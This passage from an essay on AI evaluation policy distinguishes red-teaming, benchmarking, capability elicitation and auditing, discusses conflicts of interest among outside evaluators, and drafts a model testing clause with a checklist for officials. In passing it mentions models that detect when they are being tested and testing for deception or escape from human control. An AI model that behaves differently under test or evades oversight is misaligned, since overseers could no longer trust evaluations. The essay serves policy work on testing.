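Comparing attack success rates can still be useful. If Alder repairs its filter and repeats the same attacks with the same number of attempts and the same judge, a large fall in the rate is good evidence that the filter now resists those attacks better. Alder should check the judge's accuracy on both versions, because the repair may have changed how the assistant words its refusals. Unequal conditions can even strengthen a comparison if they favour the model that did worse. If beginners broke the rival's model in ten minutes while experts failed to break Heron in two weeks, the hospital would have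 some reason to prefer Heron, though it couldn't say how much safer Heron was.

### An outside test read as an audit

When outsiders have tested a model, readers may assume that they independently confirmed the developer's safety claims. To do that, the outsiders would have to decide what to examine, judge how serious their findings were, and control what the public read. In a comparison of eight developers published in December 2025, the Future of Life Institute recorded how far outside testing before release met these conditions. Three developers, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, had not mentioned any outside testing. The table shows the other five.

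| Developer | Outside testers | Longest continuous access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deception | Not given | Testers could publish after company review and possible redaction |
| OpenAI | Nine named organisations | Two to three weeks | Findings from before release needed approval; OpenAI had the final say on its system card |
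| Google DeepMind | Unnamed organisations | Three to five weeks | DeepMind staff wrote the reports |
| xAI | Unnamed organisations | More than five weeks | Testers could publish after company review and possible redaction |
| Z.ai | A Chinese state research academy | Not given | Testers could publish without approval after release |

Google DeepMind let the outside testers choose their own methods and paid them for their time. Its own experts then reviewed the model's answers, rated how severe the harms were, and wrote the reports. If Alder used this arrangement, Birch could discover the stage-play prompt and Alder could rate the harm as minor. Readers might then mistake Alder's rating for Birch's.

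Testing can also come too late to influence a decision. OpenAI's outside tests ended after it had deployed the model widely inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) similarly objects to testing only the finished model, since a model could do serious damage inside the company developing it long before release. The point about timing is sound, though Apollo has an interest in the conclusion because it has been preparing to do embedded work itself.

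In a more recent example, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September. METR wanted to know whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. It ran five tasks through an API over ten business days, without payment. METR drafted a summary, which Anthropic could edit, and METR approved the final text. METR wrote that its work was "not meant to verify claims about compliance with any specific threshold".

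Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) concludes that the model's AI research abilities remain far from replacing the company's own researchers, and adds that external testing produced findings "consistent with this determination". This is compatible with METR's account, but a reader of only the executive summary could think that METR had checked whether Anthropic applied its own policy correctly. METR expressly said it had not set out to do that.

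Journalists also blur the difference. Krywko calls the people who test advanced models "auditors" in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* The summary of News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes "mandatory AI audits, conducted by AI evaluators". An evaluator can carry out an audit, but a reader could easily take this phrase to mean that any work by an evaluator is an audit.

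Some outside reviews already come close to auditing, which is the best argument for treating them as audits. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines part of a risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026. It draws on an earlier review, for which METR saw five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR also tried to mark each conclusion that depended on private evidence. Checking a company's written claims against its private records is much of what an auditor does. But Brundage and colleagues found that even the best outside assessments of AI lacked features that are standard in older industries. The Frontier Model Forum adds that, without technical standards, assessors design and analyse their studies differently, which makes the results hard to compare.

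### The dispute over Anthropic's independent evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to go further by embedding outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) named the consulting firm Accenture as a partner, and each company expects to invest at least 1 billion dollars over five years. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive this access and would publish its risk assessments.

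Anthropic reasons that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators can study the private material and tell the public their conclusions. Anthropic wants them to be expert and independent, which includes holding no equity in the company. It also accepts that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and that it remains responsible for safety.

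Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether this approach would create meaningful oversight. The answer depends partly on who pays. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic thinks the money should come from a shared fund or from government, but neither source exists yet. Accenture may be large enough to survive without Anthropic's fees, but it could still be reluctant to criticise a company whose product it relies on and whose contract it wants to keep.

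METR doesn't have the same financial conflict, since it takes no funding from the leading developers, but its critics object to its personal ties. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead outside investigators of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR replied that he joined the board after the investigation had ended. An Anthropic employee had also recently moved to METR. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that accountants would have to withdraw from an audit over relationships like these.

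Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, finds similar links across the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that has called for "meaningfully independent" evaluators. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) says the employment check in the forum's own independence standard misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. The standard also can't prevent an evaluator from softening a report in the hope of being invited back. These posts are polemical, but anyone can check the alleged gaps against the standard. California's new law on AI auditors has a similar gap on future jobs.

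Companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small, and that people who have worked at a leading developer are well suited to testing its models. They have a fair point about skill, and a rule that excluded everyone with a friend at Anthropic or OpenAI might leave few people able to do the work. But skill doesn't make a tester independent, and a waiting period between jobs would exclude far fewer people than a ban.

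How much an evaluator's independence matters depends on what it reports. If METR published an attack that worked, others could repeat it without trusting METR. Readers would have to trust that METR had looked hard if it reported finding nothing, and friendship or the hope of a job could weaken the search without anyone lying. Independence matters most for an auditor's opinion, because the auditor relies on records that outsiders will never see.

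Gyges also objects that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time, which better staffing rules would not change. Developers also choose which outsiders to admit. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported that Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, judges that they have less than the employee-level access its chief executive had promised. He praises the choice of assessors and points out that nobody had forced OpenAI to appoint them.

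Even a fully independent evaluator needs something definite to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing", because companies don't make standardised safety claims that anyone can cleanly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, also reports doubts about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state their safety claims and evaluators try to verify or falsify them in public reports. This would bring evaluation closer to auditing, though developers could still choose claims that are easy to defend.

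### A low benchmark score read as proof of inability

A regulator who concludes from a low score that a model is below a danger threshold is assuming that the testers elicited the model's best performance. This assumption can be badly wrong. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 tripled when OpenAI switched on two settings.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) treats a test result as a lower bound on ability. Precautions must at least cover what the model has done, but the score doesn't show how much further they should go. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* adds that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all use test results to decide whether a model has crossed their risk thresholds, although models are increasingly able to detect when they are being tested.

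The inference is more reasonable when the score is far below the threshold. Suppose the threshold is solving hacking challenges that take an expert eight hours. If a skilled team spent months on elicitation and Heron still failed most challenges that take an expert ten minutes, Alder could reasonably act as if Heron were below the threshold, since waiting for proof of inability would prevent any release. This would still be a judgement, so Alder should repeat the test when better tools appear.

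### A compliance audit read as a verdict on safety

If an auditor confirms that Alder followed the rules, customers may conclude that Heron is safe, which assumes that the rules were demanding enough. New York City's hiring law sets no minimum result for an audit, yet one vendor presented its audit as proof that its screening features were free of bias. Auditors in Illinois will have to check developers against frameworks that the developers wrote themselves.

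A favourable audit is still some evidence of safety. A company that keeps accurate test logs and follows its own procedures is more likely to notice a dangerous fault than one that does neither, and its published results deserve more trust.

### Different duties counted as one

People who compare laws can make a similar mistake by giving equal credit to different duties. For example, a researcher might give one point for "testing and oversight" to a country that requires red-teaming before release, and one point to a country that requires an annual audit of the developer. The two countries would then look equally strict, even though the first doesn't require anyone to inspect the developer's records and the second doesn't require anyone to attack the model.

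The White House accord signed in September has the same ambiguity. As Anthropic describes it, companies pledged to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators". A company could say it had kept this pledge whether it hired a firm to attack its model for two weeks or opened its records to an auditor for a year.

In *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) propose a more careful way to compare countries. They cover the policies of seven countries and the European Union as of August 2026, and assess each government's whole set of laws, guidance and institutions instead of its best-known law. Scorers divide each criterion into sub-criteria and compare the policies with ordered descriptions of what earns a low or a high score. They must cite the provision behind each score and record legal force separately, so that a voluntary guideline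 doesn't count as a binding duty.

These rules partly solve the problem, because a reader who doubts a score can look up the provision and see whether it requires attacks on a model or an inspection of a company. But an ordered scale can only show more or less of one thing. If red-teaming and auditing share a scale, scorers have to rank one above the other or treat them as equal, although an audit isn't a stronger form of red-teaming. If each had its own sub-criterion, a country that required both would score higher than a country that required only one, and readers could see which requirement was missing.

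Prabhakar and colleagues have a practical reason to use few criteria. A comparison that scored every kind of test separately would be long and hard to use, and a country with any testing duty does differ from one with none. They also state that their scores describe what policies provide on paper, not how well governments enforce them. New York City's law would earn credit for requiring independent audits, even though few of the employers in the Cornell study had published one.

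### The system card for Claude Opus 5.5

Developers' documents can be sorted the same way. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September 2026, uses "evaluations" for nearly everything. The table sorts its main tests into the four activities.

| Test | Who did it | Activity | Strongest claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Anthropic | Capability elicitation | The model still has several weaknesses that kept Claude Mythos 5.1 below the higher threshold |
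| AI research | Anthropic, and METR separately | Capability elicitation | Neither found evidence that the model can replace Anthropic's researchers |
| Hacking tasks | Anthropic | Benchmarking | The model does at least as well as Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 on these tasks |
| Search for critical jailbreaks | Anthropic | Red-teaming | Anthropic has not found one so far |
| Single harmful requests | Anthropic | Benchmarking | The model gives harmless answers slightly less often than Opus 5 |
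| Malicious requests to an agent, without the usual safeguards | Anthropic | Benchmarking | The model refuses less often than any other model tested |
| Simulated influence campaign | Anthropic | Capability elicitation | A version with reduced safety training is more capable than Opus 5 |
| Prompt injection | Anthropic | Benchmarking, with a set of attacks | The model resists these attacks about as well as Opus 5, or better |
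| "Automated behavioral audit" | Anthropic | Benchmarking | The model has the best overall results so far on these scenarios |

Some of these classifications are debatable. A set of hacking tasks becomes part of capability elicitation if the testers keep improving the model's tools until its score stops rising. An automated attack that adapts to each answer is closer to red-teaming, even if it produces a score.

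The "automated behavioral audit" is the entry most likely to mislead, because Anthropic designed the test, ran it and reported the scores, and nobody independent gave a signed opinion. Anthropic uses it to compare its models across roughly 2,000 scenarios (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) mentions testing by external evaluators in one sentence and the behavioural audit in the next, so a hurried reader could easily think the audit was external. But Anthropic calls the audit "our" test and explains that it consists of simulated scenarios, so a careful reader can tell what it is.

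Several results describe the model, not the product customers use. The high rate of compliance with malicious requests comes from tests without the safeguards Anthropic adds in production. That rate is a reason to check those safeguards closely, but it doesn't show how often the finished product would help a criminal. The influence-campaign result comes from a version with reduced safety training, so it is useful for judging what someone who stole the model's weights could do with them.

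The claims about danger thresholds are weaker than those about scores. Anthropic bases its judgement that Opus 5.5 is below the higher biological threshold partly on the model's resemblance to Mythos 5.1, so if testers failed to bring out an ability in Mythos 5.1, they may have missed it in Opus 5.5 too. On AI research, Anthropic reports that its internal measures don't show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of development. METR later estimated a factor of about 1.9, and possibly more. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, but they give little reason to be confident that the pace is well below double.

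None of the tests in the table is an audit in the sense of an independent check against stated criteria. An auditor could have asked whether the version METR tested was the one Anthropic released, and whether Anthropic had decided before it saw the results which weaknesses would rule out the higher biological threshold.

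## How to write a testing requirement, and the case for broad terms

To prevent these misunderstandings, a legislator could define red-teaming, benchmarking, capability elicitation and auditing in a statute and require each by name. Some people who work on AI testing would advise broad wording instead.

### Why some experts prefer broad terms

Testing methods change faster than legislatures can amend statutes. When NIST asked for public advice after President Biden's executive order, *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems* (Ee, Kraprayoon and colleagues, 2024) recommended that NIST's guidelines specify what a test of dangerous capabilities should establish and let testers choose the technique, because a rigid method may soon be obsolete. If a law had named SWE-bench Verified, developers would still have to run it even though OpenAI has since abandoned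 it.

The right combination of tests also differs between models. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), it depends on how close a model is to a danger threshold, how people will use it, which risks are a concern and what expertise the developer already has. The forum has an interest in flexibility because it represents companies that would have to comply with any rule, but a fixed list of tests could still waste effort on a weak model and miss the main danger of a strong one.

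Strict definitions are also awkward because the activities overlap. Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST’s Development of Guidelines on Red-teaming for Generative AI* (2024) describes a February 2024 workshop where a tool called the "Red Teaming Resistance Benchmark" was mentioned. A program that invents new attacks after each refusal behaves like a red-teamer, but testers can run it the same way on every model and publish a score, as they would with a benchmark. A statute that limited red-teaming to human attackers would exclude such a program. Definitions of auditing conflict too. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) treats audits as checks on a system's outcomes, usually after deployment, and uses "assurance" for work that also covers the process of building it. Much of what an Illinois auditor will do falls outside that definition of auditing.

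Finally, a company can see from a narrow definition how little it has to do. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights non-profit, judges in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that New York City's hiring-tool law was probably too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

### What a vague duty permits

The main objection to broad terms is that a developer can comply by running the least demanding test they cover. In *Assessing AI* (2025), a report for CDT, Bogen finds that red-teaming requirements are "often too vague to be useful", because the term doesn't specify how widely the testers should search or how independent they should be. In a later talk, Bogen warned that such exercises can create "false confidence", since a company can point to them whether or not they exposed any real risk.

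Ee and colleagues made a similar complaint in their comment to NIST. They described four kinds of exercise that people call red-teaming, with an example of each.

| Kind of exercise | Example | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Stress-testing by the developer's own experts | Microsoft's tests of GPT-4 and Bing | 20 experts, then more than 50 in weekly sessions |
| Stress-testing by outside experts | OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 | 50 experts for 10 to 40 hours each |
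| Public competition | DEF CON, 2023 | About 2,200 people for 50 minutes each |
| Simulation of a particular attacker | RAND's study of planning a biological attack | 14 teams of three, with eight experts judging the plans |

A minimum number of hours alone would not distinguish these exercises. OpenAI's experts worked 500 to 2,000 hours in total, which would have cost $50,000 to $200,000 at about $100 an hour. The DEF CON visitors could have spent about 1,800 hours between them, but none had time to pursue a difficult attack for a second day. RAND gave some teams a language model and others only the internet, so its exercise was also an uplift study.

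Even specialists can read more into a broad definition than it contains. According to Carnegie Mellon's account of the workshop, the executive order defined red-teaming as testing "using adversarial methods", but the order said only that red-teaming is most often done this way.

Vague duties also produce results that a regulator can't compare. In a workshop speech described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury, the head of Humane Intelligence, objected that companies write their own tests and grade themselves. She argued that this can bias the results and make them harder to standardise or apply elsewhere. Experts at the same workshop asked for standard practices and better terminology, according to Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy.

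### Broad duties with precise reports

One compromise would let developers choose their methods but make them all report the same details. Ee and colleagues want NIST to define the different kinds of red-teaming but avoid prescribing techniques. A rule can require testers to simulate a well-funded attacker without listing the attacks they must try.

Standard reports would make comparison much easier. A regulator could see that one developer had given its testers 50 minutes and another 40 hours. But reporting alone would not improve the testing. Alder could file a complete and truthful report that one employee had attacked Heron for an afternoon, even though that test would be nearly worthless.

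The EU's Digital Services Act shows this weakness. It requires the largest online platforms to have an independent audit every year, and the auditor's conclusion must be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". These conclusions are easy to compare, but Bogen doubts that the audits will lead to the right changes, because the law doesn't set concrete expectations for how platforms should deal with particular risks.

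California's SB 53, passed in 2025, also gives developers a lot of freedom. According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the law relies on developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and on government bodies to verify their claims. The law is meant to produce evidence that later policies can use.

The Carnegie report advises California to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. It also says that the early decision about how detailed developers' safety frameworks should be will affect how the state manages risk for years. If a framework is vague, officials will have few definite claims to verify. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, which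 the law affects.

In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group ARI argues that without a robust requirement for third-party verification, California may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. ARI was arguing against copying SB 53 nationally, but the Carnegie report also wants stronger assessment, so the two disagree less about the gap in verification than about how good a model the law is. Another California bill, SB 813, may fill part of that gap. Stan's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that the state passed the bill, which provides for certifying independent verifiers by 2028.

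The case for broad terms is therefore strong for testing methods but weak for the rest of a testing duty. A legislator can let testers choose their attacks and still specify what they must find out, who they must be and what happens after a bad result. Figures that will soon be out of date can go in guidance that a regulator updates, much as the EU's code of practice adds detail to Article 55.

### Matching the test to its purpose

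Drafters need to decide what a test is for before choosing one. Bogen's *Assessing AI* sorts the aims of assessment into four groups: informing people about a system's risks, evaluating whether the system or its safeguards are adequate, communicating the results, and changing how companies behave. It then classifies assessments by scope and independence.

| Scope | What testers examine | Example |
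|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Any harm, including ones nobody has listed | Open-ended red-teaming |
| Structured | A defined list of harms | A review against NIST's list of risks from generative AI |
| Focused | One harm or one procedural requirement | A study of a system's effect on elections |
| Specific | One harm or requirement, with a fixed measure | An impact ratio for a hiring tool |

"Red-teaming" can cover exercises with different aims. A red team looking for unforeseen harms should include many kinds of people and let them use the system freely, while one checking a weapons filter may need a few specialists and an exact definition of failure. If Alder's contract with Birch just says "red-teaming", Birch may assemble the wrong team.

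A narrow scope makes it easier to act on a result, because officials can attach a penalty or a sales ban to a number. But testers may then stop looking for harms that the number doesn't measure. An exploratory search may reveal something new, but it is hard to tell whether the testers searched hard enough, and a company running its own search can avoid awkward subjects. Bogen therefore recommends using exploratory work to design specific tests, and continuing it afterwards.

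Independence is a separate choice, and more independent evaluators often have less access. Bogen ranks a developer's own staff lowest for independence, contracted outsiders in the middle, and journalists and academics who work without the company's permission highest. Those journalists and academics usually see only the public version, when harm may already have begun. Bogen rates METR's early work with developers as low in independence, even though METR is an outside body.

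CDT followed this mapping in September 2026 with eight factors that effective third-party assessment requires. It was responding to proposals that ranged from audits of particular uses to government approval before release. CDT warned that a badly designed scheme could overlook the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (CDT, 2026) adds that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want are still very hard to build, and that experts agree on little about which risks matter most. Better drafting can't remove either difficulty, but it can reveal disagreements before testing starts.

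### What a clause has to settle

A usable testing clause specifies nine things: what is tested, what question the test should answer, what method is used, what access the testers have, who they are and how independent they are, what counts as passing, what happens after a failure, what the testers must disclose, and what limits they must state. Hoda Heidari, a Carnegie Mellon professor, presented a similar list for red-teaming at the February workshop, and Feffer and colleagues' question bank covers many of the same details.

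Heidari says organisers should specify whether they are testing a model alone or the wider system, which version, and with which safeguards. The question should be narrow enough to answer with a test. "Is Heron safe?" is too broad, but "Can an outsider get a working poisoning method from the chat assistant?" is narrow enough. A requirement that sets a minimum level of skill and effort will usually last longer than one that names a technique.

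Evaluators need access that suits the question they are asking. Ee and colleagues suggest giving outsiders a research connection that lets them, for example, fine-tune the model. But more access doesn't guarantee a better answer, a point Brookings makes in the title of *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). An evaluator working inside Alder might still spend a year on unimportant questions.

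Independence needs the most careful wording. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, proposes that AI companies should not own, govern or have other significant business with an evaluator, that an evaluator's pay should not depend on its findings, and that evaluators should keep full editorial control. Bak-Coleman shows how a rule can cover ownership and still fall short. The forum's separate independence standard requires evaluators to disclose a competitor's ownership stake but doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them, and evaluators' donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

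Computing costs can also make evaluators dependent on the developer. Stan reports that METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 worth of model access, which OpenAI paid for. A clause could require the developer to provide this access and bar it from monitoring or rationing the work.

Two audits of hiring software show how much the contract matters. The vendor HireVue hired an audit firm, then made readers accept a legal agreement before seeing the report, which didn't disclose how much the company had influenced the wording. Another vendor, pymetrics, paid academics through a research grant to their university before they delivered their results. The company could remove proprietary information but not otherwise edit the findings, and the researchers published the contract and budget. Other scholars still criticised the arrangement as a conflict of interest, but they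 could base their criticism on the published terms.

A clause should also specify who chooses the tester. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that AI safety claims still rely entirely on companies' own evaluations or on vendors that companies select. Bogen describes another approach, used in a settlement between Meta and the US Department of Justice. Meta could propose a reviewer for its compliance reports, but the government could reject that reviewer and ask a court to choose someone else.

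The criterion for passing must exist before the test starts. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations*, from the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, cites a suggestion that audits should stay close to yes-or-no questions if auditors are to be liable for false assurance. Where there is no agreed standard, auditors may have to weigh several factors instead, which makes readers more dependent on a full account of the audit's scope and methods.

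A clause also needs a consequence for bad results, since companies often fail to act on those from their internal evaluations, according to research Bogen cites. She also wants testers to publish their methods, their assumptions and the version they examined. California's AB 1405 already requires auditors to state the limits of their work, and the same rule would be useful for every kind of test.

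### One clause, rewritten

Suppose a state enacts this invented clause: "Before releasing an advanced model, a developer shall ensure that it undergoes red-teaming and evaluation by independent experts." Alder could comply in at least three ways.

The developer could hire two professors to run 500 published attack prompts on the chat assistant, which would take a day and produce a failure rate. It could hire Birch to attack the assistant for two weeks and produce a list of faults, with no failure rate. Or it could hire biologists to test Heron without its filter, who would report what the model can do but not whether customers could get past the safeguards. If three developers each chose a different option, the state would receive three reports that it could not compare. The clause would also let all three release their models regardless of the results.

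The rewritten version separates the duties. Its figures are illustrative, and a regulator could update them in a schedule.

1. **Dangerous abilities.** Before release, an outside team shall test whether the model can produce workable instructions for the steps in making a biological or chemical weapon that the regulator has listed. The team shall test the final version, without safeguards, using the tools and training methods that a well-funded attacker could obtain. The regulator shall set the danger threshold before testing begins. If the model reaches it, the developer shall not release the model until the regulator has approved its safeguards and the security of its weights.
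2. **Attacks on safeguards.** At least five outside specialists shall attack each product based on the model for at least 80 hours each, with the safeguards that customers will face. They shall choose their own methods, may report any kind of harm, and shall rate the severity of each failure. The developer shall not release the product until the specialists confirm that their severe attacks, and close variations on them, no longer work.
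3. **Failure rate.** The developer shall send each product at least 3,000 unrelated harmful requests from a private pool that the regulator maintains, and shall fix the number in advance. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate must be below 0.1 per cent. If it is not, the developer shall repair the product and repeat the test with new requests.
4. **Audit.** Every year, an auditor who did none of this testing shall examine the developer's records and sign an opinion on whether it met the first three duties for every version it released. The developer shall correct any material breach within 30 days or withdraw the product.
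5. **Independence and reports.** The developer shall not own an outside tester or auditor, give it other significant business or make its fee depend on the findings. Everyone who carries out a test or audit shall publish the version, method, hours, access, payment, results and limits. The developer may not edit these reports, but the regulator may withhold details that would help an attacker.

All three of Alder's earlier options now fall short. The professors used too few prompts, Birch didn't attack the coding agent, and the biologists' work covers only the first duty. Alder may run the failure-rate test itself, because the regulator supplies the requests and the auditor can check the logs. Hiring outsiders for that routine work would add cost but little credibility.

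The number of requests has to be fixed in advance, because extending the test after a failure gives a product that should not pass a better chance of passing. With 3,000 independent requests, the upper bound on the failure rate is below 0.1 per cent only if there are no failures. With one failure, Alder would need about 4,750 requests. Suppose Alder could add 1,750 requests after seeing one failure in the first 3,000. A product that really failed once in 1,000 requests would have a 5.0 per cent chance of passing at the first stage. It would also have a 14.9 per cent chance of failing exactly once at that stage, and then a 17.4 per cent chance of completing the extension without another failure. Its total chance of passing would be 0.050 + 0.149 × 0.174, or about 7.6 per cent, instead of the intended 5.

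Supporters of broad terms could still object to the cost. A small developer might struggle to pay for several outside teams, and there may not be enough qualified people to staff them. The state could respond by limiting the first and fourth duties to the most capable models. Supporters could also object that the first duty covers only weapons, and a model might be more dangerous in some way the legislature didn't foresee. The specialists in the second duty can look for other harms, but they test products with the safeguards in place, so they could miss a dangerous ability that appears only when someone removes those safeguards. The regulator would therefore need the power to add new abilities to its list.

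The hardest part is still setting the danger threshold, which depends on scientific judgement. The rewritten clause requires the regulator to commit to a threshold before anyone knows the result, and publishing the reports lets outsiders criticise its choice.

### Questions to ask when a model "was tested"

An official who hears that a model "was tested" can ask the following questions without any technical training.

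- Which version did you test, and is it the one on sale? If the developer kept training the model afterwards, ask what changed.
- What were the testers trying to find out? "Whether it's safe" is not a usable answer.
- Were the safeguards on, as customers will have them, or off?
- Who chose the testers, who paid them, and could they publish without permission?
- How much time did they have, and what were they not allowed to see?
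- What result would have delayed the release, and who decided that before the test?
- What did the testers find, and what did you change because of it?
- If they found nothing, have they ever caught a serious fault that you already knew about?
- Which products, uses and dangers has nobody tested?
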